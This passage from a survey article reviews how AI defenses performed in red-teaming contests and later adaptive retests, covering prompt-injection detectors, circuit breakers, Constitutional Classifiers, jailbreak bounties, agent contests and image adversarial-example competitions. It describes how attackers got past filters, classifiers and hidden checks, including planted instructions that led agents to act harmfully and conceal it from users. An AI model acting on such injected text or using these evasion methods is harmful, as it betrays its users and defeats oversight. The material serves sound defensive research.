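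Contestants knew in general how each defense worked. After each attempt, they learned whether the assistant had received the email, whether a detector had flagged it and whether the assistant had tried to send the message. Failed attempts cost nothing. The organisers chose four defenses and also combined them as a fifth:

- Spotlighting marks the text of incoming emails and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in marked text.
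- Prompt Shield is a Microsoft classifier that looks for prompt injections in the text.
- An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to flag prompt injections.
- TaskTracker compares the assistant's internal activations before and after it reads the emails, and flags signs that it has drifted from the user's task.

The table's first results column gives the share of teams that eventually beat each defense, out of those that tried. It covers the first phase, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, in a scenario where the message had to contain a confidential figure. The number of tries is an average over all scenarios and includes only teams that succeeded. The last column comes from a later test on 1,000 real emails.

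| Defense | Teams that beat it | Tries before first success | Real emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 10.0% |

Prompt Shield did worst, but it was also the only detector that raised no false alarms on real emails. A more sensitive setting would have caught more attacks, but the setting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On artificial emails, with both detectors set to raise no false alarms, the judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant try to send an email, while Prompt Shield caught 60.4%.

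The organisers obtained that 99.4% by replaying attacks, many of which contestants had written against other defenses, so it does not measure the judge's resistance to an adaptive attacker. Nearly a third of the teams that tried to beat the judge in the confidential-figure scenario succeeded.

Spotlighting also gave a misleading result on Phi-3, the contest's other model. Almost no attack succeeded in scenarios with many emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the marking confused the model so much that it couldn't process the emails properly. They consider the GPT-4o-mini results more realistic because that model remained useful.

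For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions and blocked emails resembling attacks from the first phase. Nobody then beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. This is the best result for any defense in these contests, but few teams came close to beating it. A leaderboard for the two-email scenario lists six teams that beat Prompt Shield alone on GPT-4o-mini and three that beat the judge alone. Three teams beat the combination on Phi-3. The organisers made all their changes at once, so they could not tell which ones had helped.

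No independent adaptive attackers are known to have retested Prompt Shield, TaskTracker or the judge. *Get my drift?* (2024), which introduced TaskTracker, reports two adaptive attacks by TaskTracker's own developers and says that future attacks may evade it. Five of the six developers later helped organise LLMail-Inject, but the contestants were independent of them and beat TaskTracker often enough to show that it could be evaded.

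### Twelve published defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues later tested Spotlighting and eleven other defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the broadest retest of language-model defenses so far. Three of the defenses rely on prompts, three on training the model against known attacks, four on filters, and two on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Only Spotlighting had been used in LLMail-Inject, and none of the twelve is known to have won a contest.

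The researchers used an automated search against eight of the defenses. A language model wrote an attack, received the defended system's response and revised the attack, with up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defense was a filter, the search also had access to the filter's confidence score. For the other four defenses, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, in some cases using the target's probabilities for the desired output. They used gradients against only one defense. Their attackers therefore had more information than the LLMail-Inject contestants, though mostly less than a full white-box attacker would have.

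The table covers the seven defenses that the researchers added to existing models in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that use tools. "Old attacks" means the benchmark's fixed attack text. The first four result columns are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Normal tasks completed | Old attacks | Search | Median queries to succeed | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
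| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The remaining five defenses did no better. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks; StruQ, another training method; and Data Sentinel, which checks whether incoming text disrupts a hidden task.

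Spotlighting failed on three of the four models tested. On GPT-5 Mini, it reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, which doesn't quite fit the researchers' conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness. However, the search's results varied a lot between runs, the researchers ran it only once per scenario, and they expected a larger budget to raise its success rate on GPT-5 Mini. LLMail-Inject seems to have used a more elaborate version of Spotlighting that also replaced the spaces between words with a random string, so the researchers retested the method but probably not the contest's exact defense.

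Meta SecAlign was not in LLMail-Inject, but the organisers later replayed the contest's attacks on it, and 32% succeeded. Attack success rates against it were 2% for a benchmark's old attacks, 32% for attacks that people had written against other models, and 96% for attacks made for it. The tasks differed, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that replaying contest attacks is a much harder test than a fixed benchmark and can still greatly understate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed.

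Knowing how a defense works helped the attackers, but they could often succeed without this knowledge. The MELON defense reruns the agent with a different, hidden request and flags a possible attack if the agent still takes the same actions. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants did not know that a defense might be present, but at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted. The search succeeded in 69%. Much of the contestants' advantage came from there being hundreds of them, since only one had to succeed. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two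 did worse than the search.

Success rates per submission were less informative. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of human submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. PromptGuard only blocks suspicious text, so it can hardly have made the agent easier to attack. The difference more likely reflects who attacked and how hard they tried.

Nasr and colleagues left systems such as CaMeL out of the twelve defenses they tested. These systems plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so injected instructions cannot change the plan, and the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, these systems work only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, which the researchers note makes them noticeably less useful.

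### Defenses that raise the attacker's cost

A filter can be useful even if determined attackers eventually get past it. The LLMail-Inject teams that beat the judge needed 506 tries on average, almost six times as many as teams that beat Prompt Shield. Avoiding detection also made the attacks weaker. In the first phase, the assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19% of the attacks that a detector flagged, but only 4% of the others. Fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded completely.

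Needing many attempts could hinder attackers more outside a contest. The contest gave detailed feedback and had no penalty for failure. A real attacker would rarely learn which stage had stopped an email, and hundreds of flagged emails might lead a company to block the sender or investigate.

If attackers can get feedback, automated search lets them make more attempts with little effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search typically needed 13 queries without a defense and 46 with PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters. PIGuard stopped the search in 29% of scenarios, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its normal tasks, compared with 74% without it. PromptGuard hardly affected normal tasks, but the search still succeeded 94% of the time.

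Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider filters useful as part of a larger defense, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. They report that their attacks also worked against several filters at once, but give no success rates for these combinations. They did not test TaskTracker or an LLM judge, the two strongest single defenses in LLMail-Inject. It is therefore unknown whether automated search could beat the combination of defenses that withstood the contest's second phase on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers have released everything needed to test this except Prompt Shield, the weakest detector.

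## How have frontier models fared in public red-teaming contests and afterwards?

Public red-teaming contests use attack success rates to rank models that companies have released or are about to release. Companies keep changing or replacing these models, so evaluators seldom test the same system twice.

Contestants broke every model in both of Gray Swan's big agent contests. Models have mostly ranked in a similar order in later tests, with Anthropic's Claude models at or near the top. Attack success rates have been far less stable. Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% to 63%, depending on which attacks the evaluators used and how many tries they allowed.

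### The 2025 agent contest

In the contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models from eight developers. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, the model played a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and was not allowed to show one patient another's file. In another, it played a pharmaceutical sales agent that could not legally charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and contestants tried to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each.

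Contestants could talk to the agent directly or, in some scenarios, plant instructions in material it would read. They did not know which model they were attacking. They could win prizes for the number of successful breaks, for speed, and for being first to break a model. An automated judge ruled on each attack, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. Gray Swan puts the rates for individual models between 1.47% and 6.49%, with the Claude models lowest. Still, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that contestants got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to produce. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 1,860 attempts per scenario, and even the lowest success rate would have meant about 27 successful attacks per scenario.

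Planted instructions worked much better than direct requests, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. These rates can't be compared with the 3.4%, because the overall average in the same breakdown is 12.7%. The breakdown must therefore leave out many of the failed attempts or weight them differently.

After the contest, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on 19 models. The attacks caused violations in 20 to 60% of scenarios with one query and, for most models, in close to 100% with ten.

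This test was hard but partly circular, because most of the 19 models had been in the contest and the selection included attacks that had already succeeded against them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which is better evidence because neither model had been in the contest.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more robust. Reasoning for longer made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini.

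### The indirect prompt injection contest

Dziemian and colleagues ran a narrower contest and published the results in March 2026. Attackers could only plant text in something the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

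In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second check, which gives the 8.5% success rate. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions passed the second check, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. The rates for the action alone are more relevant to someone who mainly worries about the action itself, such as a payment or a deleted file. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5, compared with seventeen times when attacks had to pass both checks.

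Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of breaks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A longer contest would probably have produced more breaks of even the best models, because the growth would have slowed if attackers had been running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve with a single message, because contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas real attackers would usually have to guess. Real attackers can sometimes send several messages, which the contest did not test.

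The contest organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run around the model, and they disabled extended reasoning on most models so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage. The ranking therefore applies to the models alone. Companies' products could do better with their filters on, and could rank in a different order.

Anthropic, whose model came first, had proposed the contest and commented on its design. Contestants saw only made-up names for the models, so they could not have favored one company's. The choice of scenarios could still have suited some models better than others, although the results show no sign of this.

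### Did the rankings and rates last?

No later public contest appears to have published results for the same 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest with new scenarios and newer models. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a relaunched arena with a $300,000 challenge, its largest prize pool so far. For now, the best evidence comes from replaying old attacks and from benchmarks.

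Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on all 13 models and on two others:

| Model | Success rate in the contest | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the contest | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

The replay rates are higher because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. Opus 4.5 stayed in first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been last by a wide margin in the contest but did better in the replay than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Gemini 3 Pro was much more robust than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

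The selection of attacks somewhat favours robust models, because most of the attacks came from models that were easy to break, and such attacks rarely work on stronger ones. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81% of the time.

Luck also affected the contest results. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A contestant who tries hundreds of messages will sometimes succeed with one that would usually fail.

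Jain and colleagues replayed attacks from their own experiments against three commercial models, and the developers ranked in the same order. Excluding attacks first discovered on the target model, 2.7% succeeded against Claude Opus, 7.3% against GPT-5.4 and 40.3% against Gemini. Including those attacks raised the rates to 10.8%, 19.4% and 60.8%. Each model faced a somewhat different set of attacks, so the exact gaps between models mean little, but the increase for Opus shows how much a model's score can depend on whether the test includes attacks discovered on that model.

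Some benchmarks also report what happens when an attacker tries repeatedly. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker with $k$ tries would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table compares this formula with measured results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks. The others come from results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark, quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

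| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, its average success rate for one try is 5%, so the formula predicts 40% after ten tries. The actual rate would be 10%, because more tries only help in the one vulnerable scenario.

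The formula therefore cannot replace testing with repeated attempts. For Opus 4.5, the 0.5% from the contest, the 2.5% from the replay and the 63% after a hundred strong attacks can all be correct.

Newer Claude models have improved on the benchmark that Schneier cites. The attack success rate after 15 tries was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark with the same name as the one Schneier cites.

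Some of this progress may be specific to known attacks. After their contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to help make them more robust. A developer that trains on those attacks, or on similar ones, should do better on a benchmark built from the contest, whether or not its next model resists new attacks. A new contest would test whether the models have also become more robust to new attacks.

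### Circuit breakers

Gray Swan's first large contest was a jailbreaking championship in September 2024. According to Dziemian's announcement, contestants competed for $40,000 by breaking as many language models as possible as quickly as possible. Models protected by circuit breakers, a training method that Gray Swan's founders had helped develop, did well.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak avoids the refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to work even if the model has started to comply. Developers train a copy of the model on harmful texts $x_s$ and harmless texts $x_r$, and compare its internal activations $h_{\text{new}}$ with those of the original model, $h_{\text{orig}}$:

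$$L = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s), h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The first term pushes the activations on harmful texts away from their original direction, so the model can no longer continue them sensibly. The second keeps the activations on harmless texts where they were, so the model remains useful. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ shift the emphasis from the first term to the second during training.

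Researchers had found weaknesses in circuit breakers before the championship. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler reported a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Their attack needed the model's weights and changed its numerical inputs directly, which an ordinary user cannot do. A month later, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reported that people who could only converse with the models succeeded more than 70% of the time against several defenses, including circuit breakers. Those defenses had seemed to stop nearly all automated attacks.

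Nasr and colleagues later trained an attacker that beat circuit breakers every time, confirming that the method does not withstand adaptive attacks. It is harder to determine how much less robust the contest's own models proved under later attacks, because later evaluators used openly available models with circuit breakers and no full table of the championship's results has turned up.

The championship's scoring may explain why the models did better there. It rewarded breaking many models quickly, so contestants had good reason to give up on a difficult one and move on. The researchers who beat circuit breakers had weeks or months to study only a few defenses.

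### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic instead put separate classifiers around the model. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* describes them as a barrier that stops jailbreak attempts from reaching the model and harmful answers from leaving it. Anthropic mainly worried that a model might help someone with basic technical skills make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would let such a person ask one question after another.

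Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called the "constitution", and uses a language model to generate many examples of each. It trains one classifier on these examples to check what users send. A second classifier checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first bounty, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be deployed. Compared with the model without classifiers, a revised version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of users' ordinary requests and cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's own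 automated test.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make the revised version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. After five days, it announced that participants had broken the system. The 339 participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Nobody broke the first version, but it was too restrictive to use, and its usable replacement was broken after less than a week in public. A later version did better, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). By January 2026, testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they had found narrower ones.

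| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| First bounty, prototype | over 3,000 | 0 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | about 3,700 | 1 |
| Later version, reported January 2026 | over 1,700 | 0 |

These results do not show that the later version is harder to break. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the chance that they find none in 1,700 hours is

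$$e^{-1700/3700} \approx 63\%$$

By the same calculation, the prototype would have had a 44% chance of lasting 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. The calculation is crude because it counts an expert's hour the same as a beginner's and estimates a rate from a single success. Other evidence may well show that the later version is better, but one would expect no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours even if nothing had improved.

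In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The institute reports that the attack produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and only needed to see whether the classifier had blocked each query. This is the most serious retest result for this defense because the attack required neither the classifier's weights nor its scores and came from outside Anthropic.

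The attack sends many queries that the classifier flags, so a developer who monitors patterns across an account's queries could notice and stop it. The institute recommended such monitoring. Human contestants in a bounty also trigger many flags, but organisers let them continue, so bounties do not test whether a developer would catch an attacker in time.

Classifiers from other developers show a similar difference between old and new attacks. *STACK* (2026) describes an open-source system that, like Anthropic's, checks both requests and answers. The system stopped every attack in an initial test on requests related to catastrophic misuse. An attack designed for such layered systems then succeeded 71% of the time when the attackers had no access to the system's internals, and 33% of the time when they had prepared it without any access to the system.

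Constitutional Classifiers are best counted as weakened, since outsiders have broken them more than once, but only with a lot of time or a great many queries. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that measures safeguards by how long experts need to break them, concludes that some have improved a great deal but all remain vulnerable. For example, the UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

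### The reported bypass of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers soon reported a way around them. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the technique got past the classifiers but describes the breach as minor. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other developers, could do the same. It had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so an attacker could get a forbidden request through without reaching anything dangerous.

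Some outside experts went further, including Katie Moussouris, the head of a cybersecurity company, who denied that it was a bypass at all (quoted in Willison, 2026). She argued that the model had done the ordinary work of defenders, and that a developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

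The 99% figure shows that the patch works against one known technique, but it is little evidence that the patch would stop variations designed after studying the new classifier. CAISI's test was broader and came from outside the company, but only Anthropic's summary of it is public. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. No results from it have been found.

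### An outside comparison of four models

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a broader outside test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers broke known jailbreak techniques into parts, wrote software to recombine the parts, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal attack.

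| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cybersecurity alone |

Fable 5 was available for only three days before its suspension, so FAR.AI probably tested it with the new classifier. If so, an outside group retested the patched system, and it withstood the attacks. The test differs from an adaptive attack because the software recombined known techniques, and nobody designed a new one for Fable 5's classifiers, as the UK institute had done for Constitutional Classifiers in February. FAR.AI also kept some of its attacks out of the test, and warns that experts could do better than its software. On some models, expert attention increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

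These reservations strengthen the result for the two weaker models, because an attacker who can break Grok 4.5 for $58 with existing techniques doesn't need a new one. FAR.AI notes that other developers already use defenses against every technique that worked. No published reply from xAI or Google has turned up, nor has any later test of a repaired version.

The price also gives a common scale, which bounties lack. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats, but no published outcome is known. No comparable results from a Google bounty have turned up either. Published results also differ in what they count as "universal". In Anthropic's demonstration it meant eight questions out of eight, while in FAR.AI's test it meant three quarters of a much longer list. An attack that gets answers to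 seven of eight questions would fail Anthropic's standard but could easily meet FAR.AI's.

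## Why did some winning defenses collapse and others hold?

The image defenses that held were trained against strong attacks, which the developers recomputed on the complete model throughout training. The defenses that collapsed had faced only weaker attacks, attacks aimed at other models, or attacks aimed at part of the defense. Some contest rules allowed weak defenses to win, though the rules did not cause the weaknesses.

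The table lists the winners so far, plus some lower-placed entries whose methods other researchers tested separately. Percentages are accuracy under attack unless marked otherwise in the cell.

| Contest | Defense | Attackers' access | Scoring | Contest result | Later result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 images, August practice round | Ensemble adversarial training | No queries | Average | 95.3% | About 5% once attackers used its weights | Collapsed |
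| 2017 images, first | TSAIL, denoiser | No queries | Average | 95.3% | White-box 0%; without queries 4 to 80% | Collapsed |
| 2017 images, second | iyswim, random resizing | No queries | Average | 92.4% | White-box 0 to 1%; without queries 9% | Collapsed |
| 2017 images, third | Anil Thomas, image transformations | No queries | Average | 91.5% | Without queries 6 to 52% | Collapsed |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge 2018, first | TRADES | 1,000 queries per image | Median of smallest successful changes | First | Entry kept a small part of its advantage; method 56.4% to 53.1% | Entry weakened, method held |
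| Adversarial Vision Challenge 2018, third | DDN training | 1,000 queries per image | Median of smallest successful changes | Third | Same check of the entry; method 67.6% to 66.4% | Entry weakened, method held |
| CAAD 2018 | Adversarial training with feature denoising | No queries | All-or-nothing | 50.6% | Related model no better than plain adversarial training | Entry not retested |
| Windows malware 2020 | PEberus | Queries | Share of samples that evaded it | 23% evaded | – | Not retested |
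| Windows malware 2021 | Ceschin and Botacin | Queries | Share of submissions that evaded it | Under 0.2% evaded | – | Not retested |
| Android malware 2025 | DeepTrust | Organisers' program, unlimited queries | Share of malware caught | 19.9% after 100 changes | – | Not retested |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | Seferbekov | No attacker | Fixed hidden videos | First | White-box attacks always succeeded | Collapsed |
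| ASVspoof 2019 | Several systems | No adaptive attacker | Fixed recordings | High-performing | Rebuilt models vulnerable | Entries not retested |
| DFGC 2022 | HanChen | Rival forgers | Detection of fakes | First | – | Not retested |
| SaTML 2024 | Hestia, decoys and filters | Unlimited practice chats | Teams that broke it | One team | – | Not retested |
| Amazon Nova 2025 | PurpCorn-PLAN | 200 conversations per attacker | Attack success and usefulness | First | – | Not retested |
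| LLMail-Inject, second phase | Organisers' combined defenses | Unlimited tries with feedback | Teams that beat it | None on GPT-4o-mini | – | Not retested |
| Gray Swan championship 2024 | Circuit breakers | Chats | Models broken, and speed | Did well | Attacks on open models succeeded every time | Method collapsed |
| Gray Swan indirect injection contest | Claude Opus 4.5 | Planted text | Attack success rate | 0.5% | 2.5% for replayed attacks; 63% after 100 strong tries | Rank held, rate did not |
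| Anthropic bounties | Constitutional Classifiers | Chats | Universal jailbreaks found | None for the prototype | Outsiders found universal jailbreaks in later versions | Weakened |

Only the image contests include both clear collapses and methods that held, so the comparisons below rely mostly on them.

### What attackers could see and try

Attackers in the 2017 contest could not query the defenses, and the top three collapsed. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, attackers could query the defenses, and two of the best-placed methods held. As in 2017, CAAD attackers could not query the defenses, but the winner got most of its robustness from adversarial training. A contest without queries can therefore produce a sound winner, but its results don't reliably distinguish a sound defense from one that resists only attacks made for other models.

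Researchers attacked the network that won the August practice round both with and without access to its weights, which provides the best evidence on how such access matters. TSAIL's attack method seldom fooled the network when the attackers computed the attack using only other networks, but it nearly always did when they included the network itself.

Letting attackers query the defense closes part of the gap between competition attacks and white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues found that the winning attacks of 2018, which were limited to 1,000 queries per image, came much closer to white-box strength than the simple attacks they had supplied at the start. Doing well against the winning attacks was therefore better evidence of white-box robustness than doing well in 2017 had been, but the entries still weakened in the organisers' own white-box check.

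Time limits explain much less. Four of the five best non-targeted attacks in 2017 used between 421 and 497 of the 500 seconds allowed per batch, so their developers would probably have used more time if they could. But Kurakin and colleagues report that the fourth-placed attack took only 76 seconds and fooled the defenses 76.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the winning attack. CAAD gave attackers about a fifth as much time per image, yet its winning defense was of the kind that tends to hold.

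Organisers limit queries because running them takes a lot of computing time. Running 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images, with 1,000 queries per image, takes two billion queries. At the 40 milliseconds per query that Brendel and colleagues allowed, this would have taken 925 days on one graphics processor. They cut this to at most 82 days by eliminating weak entries in early rounds. Allowing ten times as many queries would have taken roughly ten times as long.

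Most of the later attacks on the 2017 image defenses succeeded because researchers had better ideas, not more time. The number of tries matters more for language models, as the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 showed, because many attacks on them use trial and error.

Skill at attacking did not reliably protect a team's own defense. TSAIL won both attack tracks in 2017, but its defense collapsed. The winners of the 2018 defense track also won the targeted attack track, and their defense held.

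### Average scoring

A denoiser won the one image tournament that scored defenses by their average performance, and it later collapsed. Adversarial training won the other two image tournaments, which scored defenses by the most damaging attack on each image.

Average scoring helped TSAIL, but stricter scoring might not have produced a sound winner in 2017. Rafael Moraes's entry might have won instead, but it relied on random changes to the image and would probably fail against an attacker who had its code.

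A strict score removes defenses that fail against even one attack in the contest, but not those that would fail only against attacks nobody entered. In 2018, the scoring was strict, but the defenses were also better because teams had begun to train large networks against iterated attacks. Three tournaments are too few to separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of better methods.

Strict scoring can also leave a contest without a winning defense, as it would have in the 2020 malware contest, where one team got every sample past all three detectors.

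### Attacks that resembled the training data

TSAIL's denoiser was well prepared for the contest because it had trained on attacks much like those of many rivals. TSAIL altered 20,000 photographs with single-step and iterated gradient attacks on many networks, and trained the denoiser to undo the changes. Sangxia Huang, who came second in the non-targeted track, computed his attack on seven networks, at least four of which were among the eight that TSAIL used for its own attack.

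The one difference in Huang's attack was that it distorted the image slightly and at random before computing each gradient, so that the adversarial change would still work if a defense shifted or stretched the image. Its lowest success rate against any defense was higher than the lowest rate of any other attack in the contest.

By 2018, attackers had studied the earlier winners. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who came second in the targeted track of the Adversarial Vision Challenge, noticed that denoisers and random transformations both act as low-pass filters, which remove fine detail from an image but let smooth changes through. They therefore looked for smooth changes, and the team that came second in the non-targeted track also used smooth noise. A 2017-style denoiser would have faced attackers who were prepared to exploit its weakness to smooth changes.

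The later transfer attacks support this explanation, since adding smoothing and random resizing to TSAIL's own attack was enough to defeat the denoiser at the same pixel limit. This explanation has the most direct evidence of any offered for the collapse without white-box access.

Adversarial training can also overfit to the attacks used in training. Kurakin and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may not resist large changes to the background. The retests of TRADES and DDN training used the same kind of limit on changes as the training did, so their good results apply only to that kind of change.

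### Gradient masking and training against strong attacks

Gradient masking is the usual explanation for why defenses published in conference papers fail. Carlini (2020) recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that most of the defenses at one leading conference in 2018 had only made adversarial examples harder to find. Two years later he found the same fault in new papers, including some with long arguments that they did not have it.

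Gradient masking explains fewer of the contest results. The 2017 attackers used examples made for other models, and the 2018 attackers could see only the target's answers. Neither group needed the target's gradients, so a defending team would have gained little by masking them. TSAIL's developers had overrated their denoiser because their test attacks did not account for it, rather than because of masking.

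This mistake is common outside contests too. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses, and for seven of them they list attacking the full defense, or something close to it, as a key to success.

The methods that held were trained differently. For TRADES, DDN training and the CAAD winner, the developers ran a multi-step attack on the current network for every batch of images. If the network learned to resist one set of changes, the next attack targeted the updated network. By contrast, the denoiser's training images were fixed in advance, and the network inside the randomization entry was trained on single-step attacks, without the random layers in front of it.

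Croce and Hein's test suite, AutoAttack, includes a gradient attack that uses the usual measure of error and other attacks that do not. If the first attack alone does far worse than the full suite, the model's gradients are probably misleading. In their main comparison, 11 of 46 models lost more than 10 percentage points of their reported accuracy under the full suite. For 9 of these 11, the first attack left accuracy at least 13 points higher than the suite did. Only one of the other 35 models had such a large gap.

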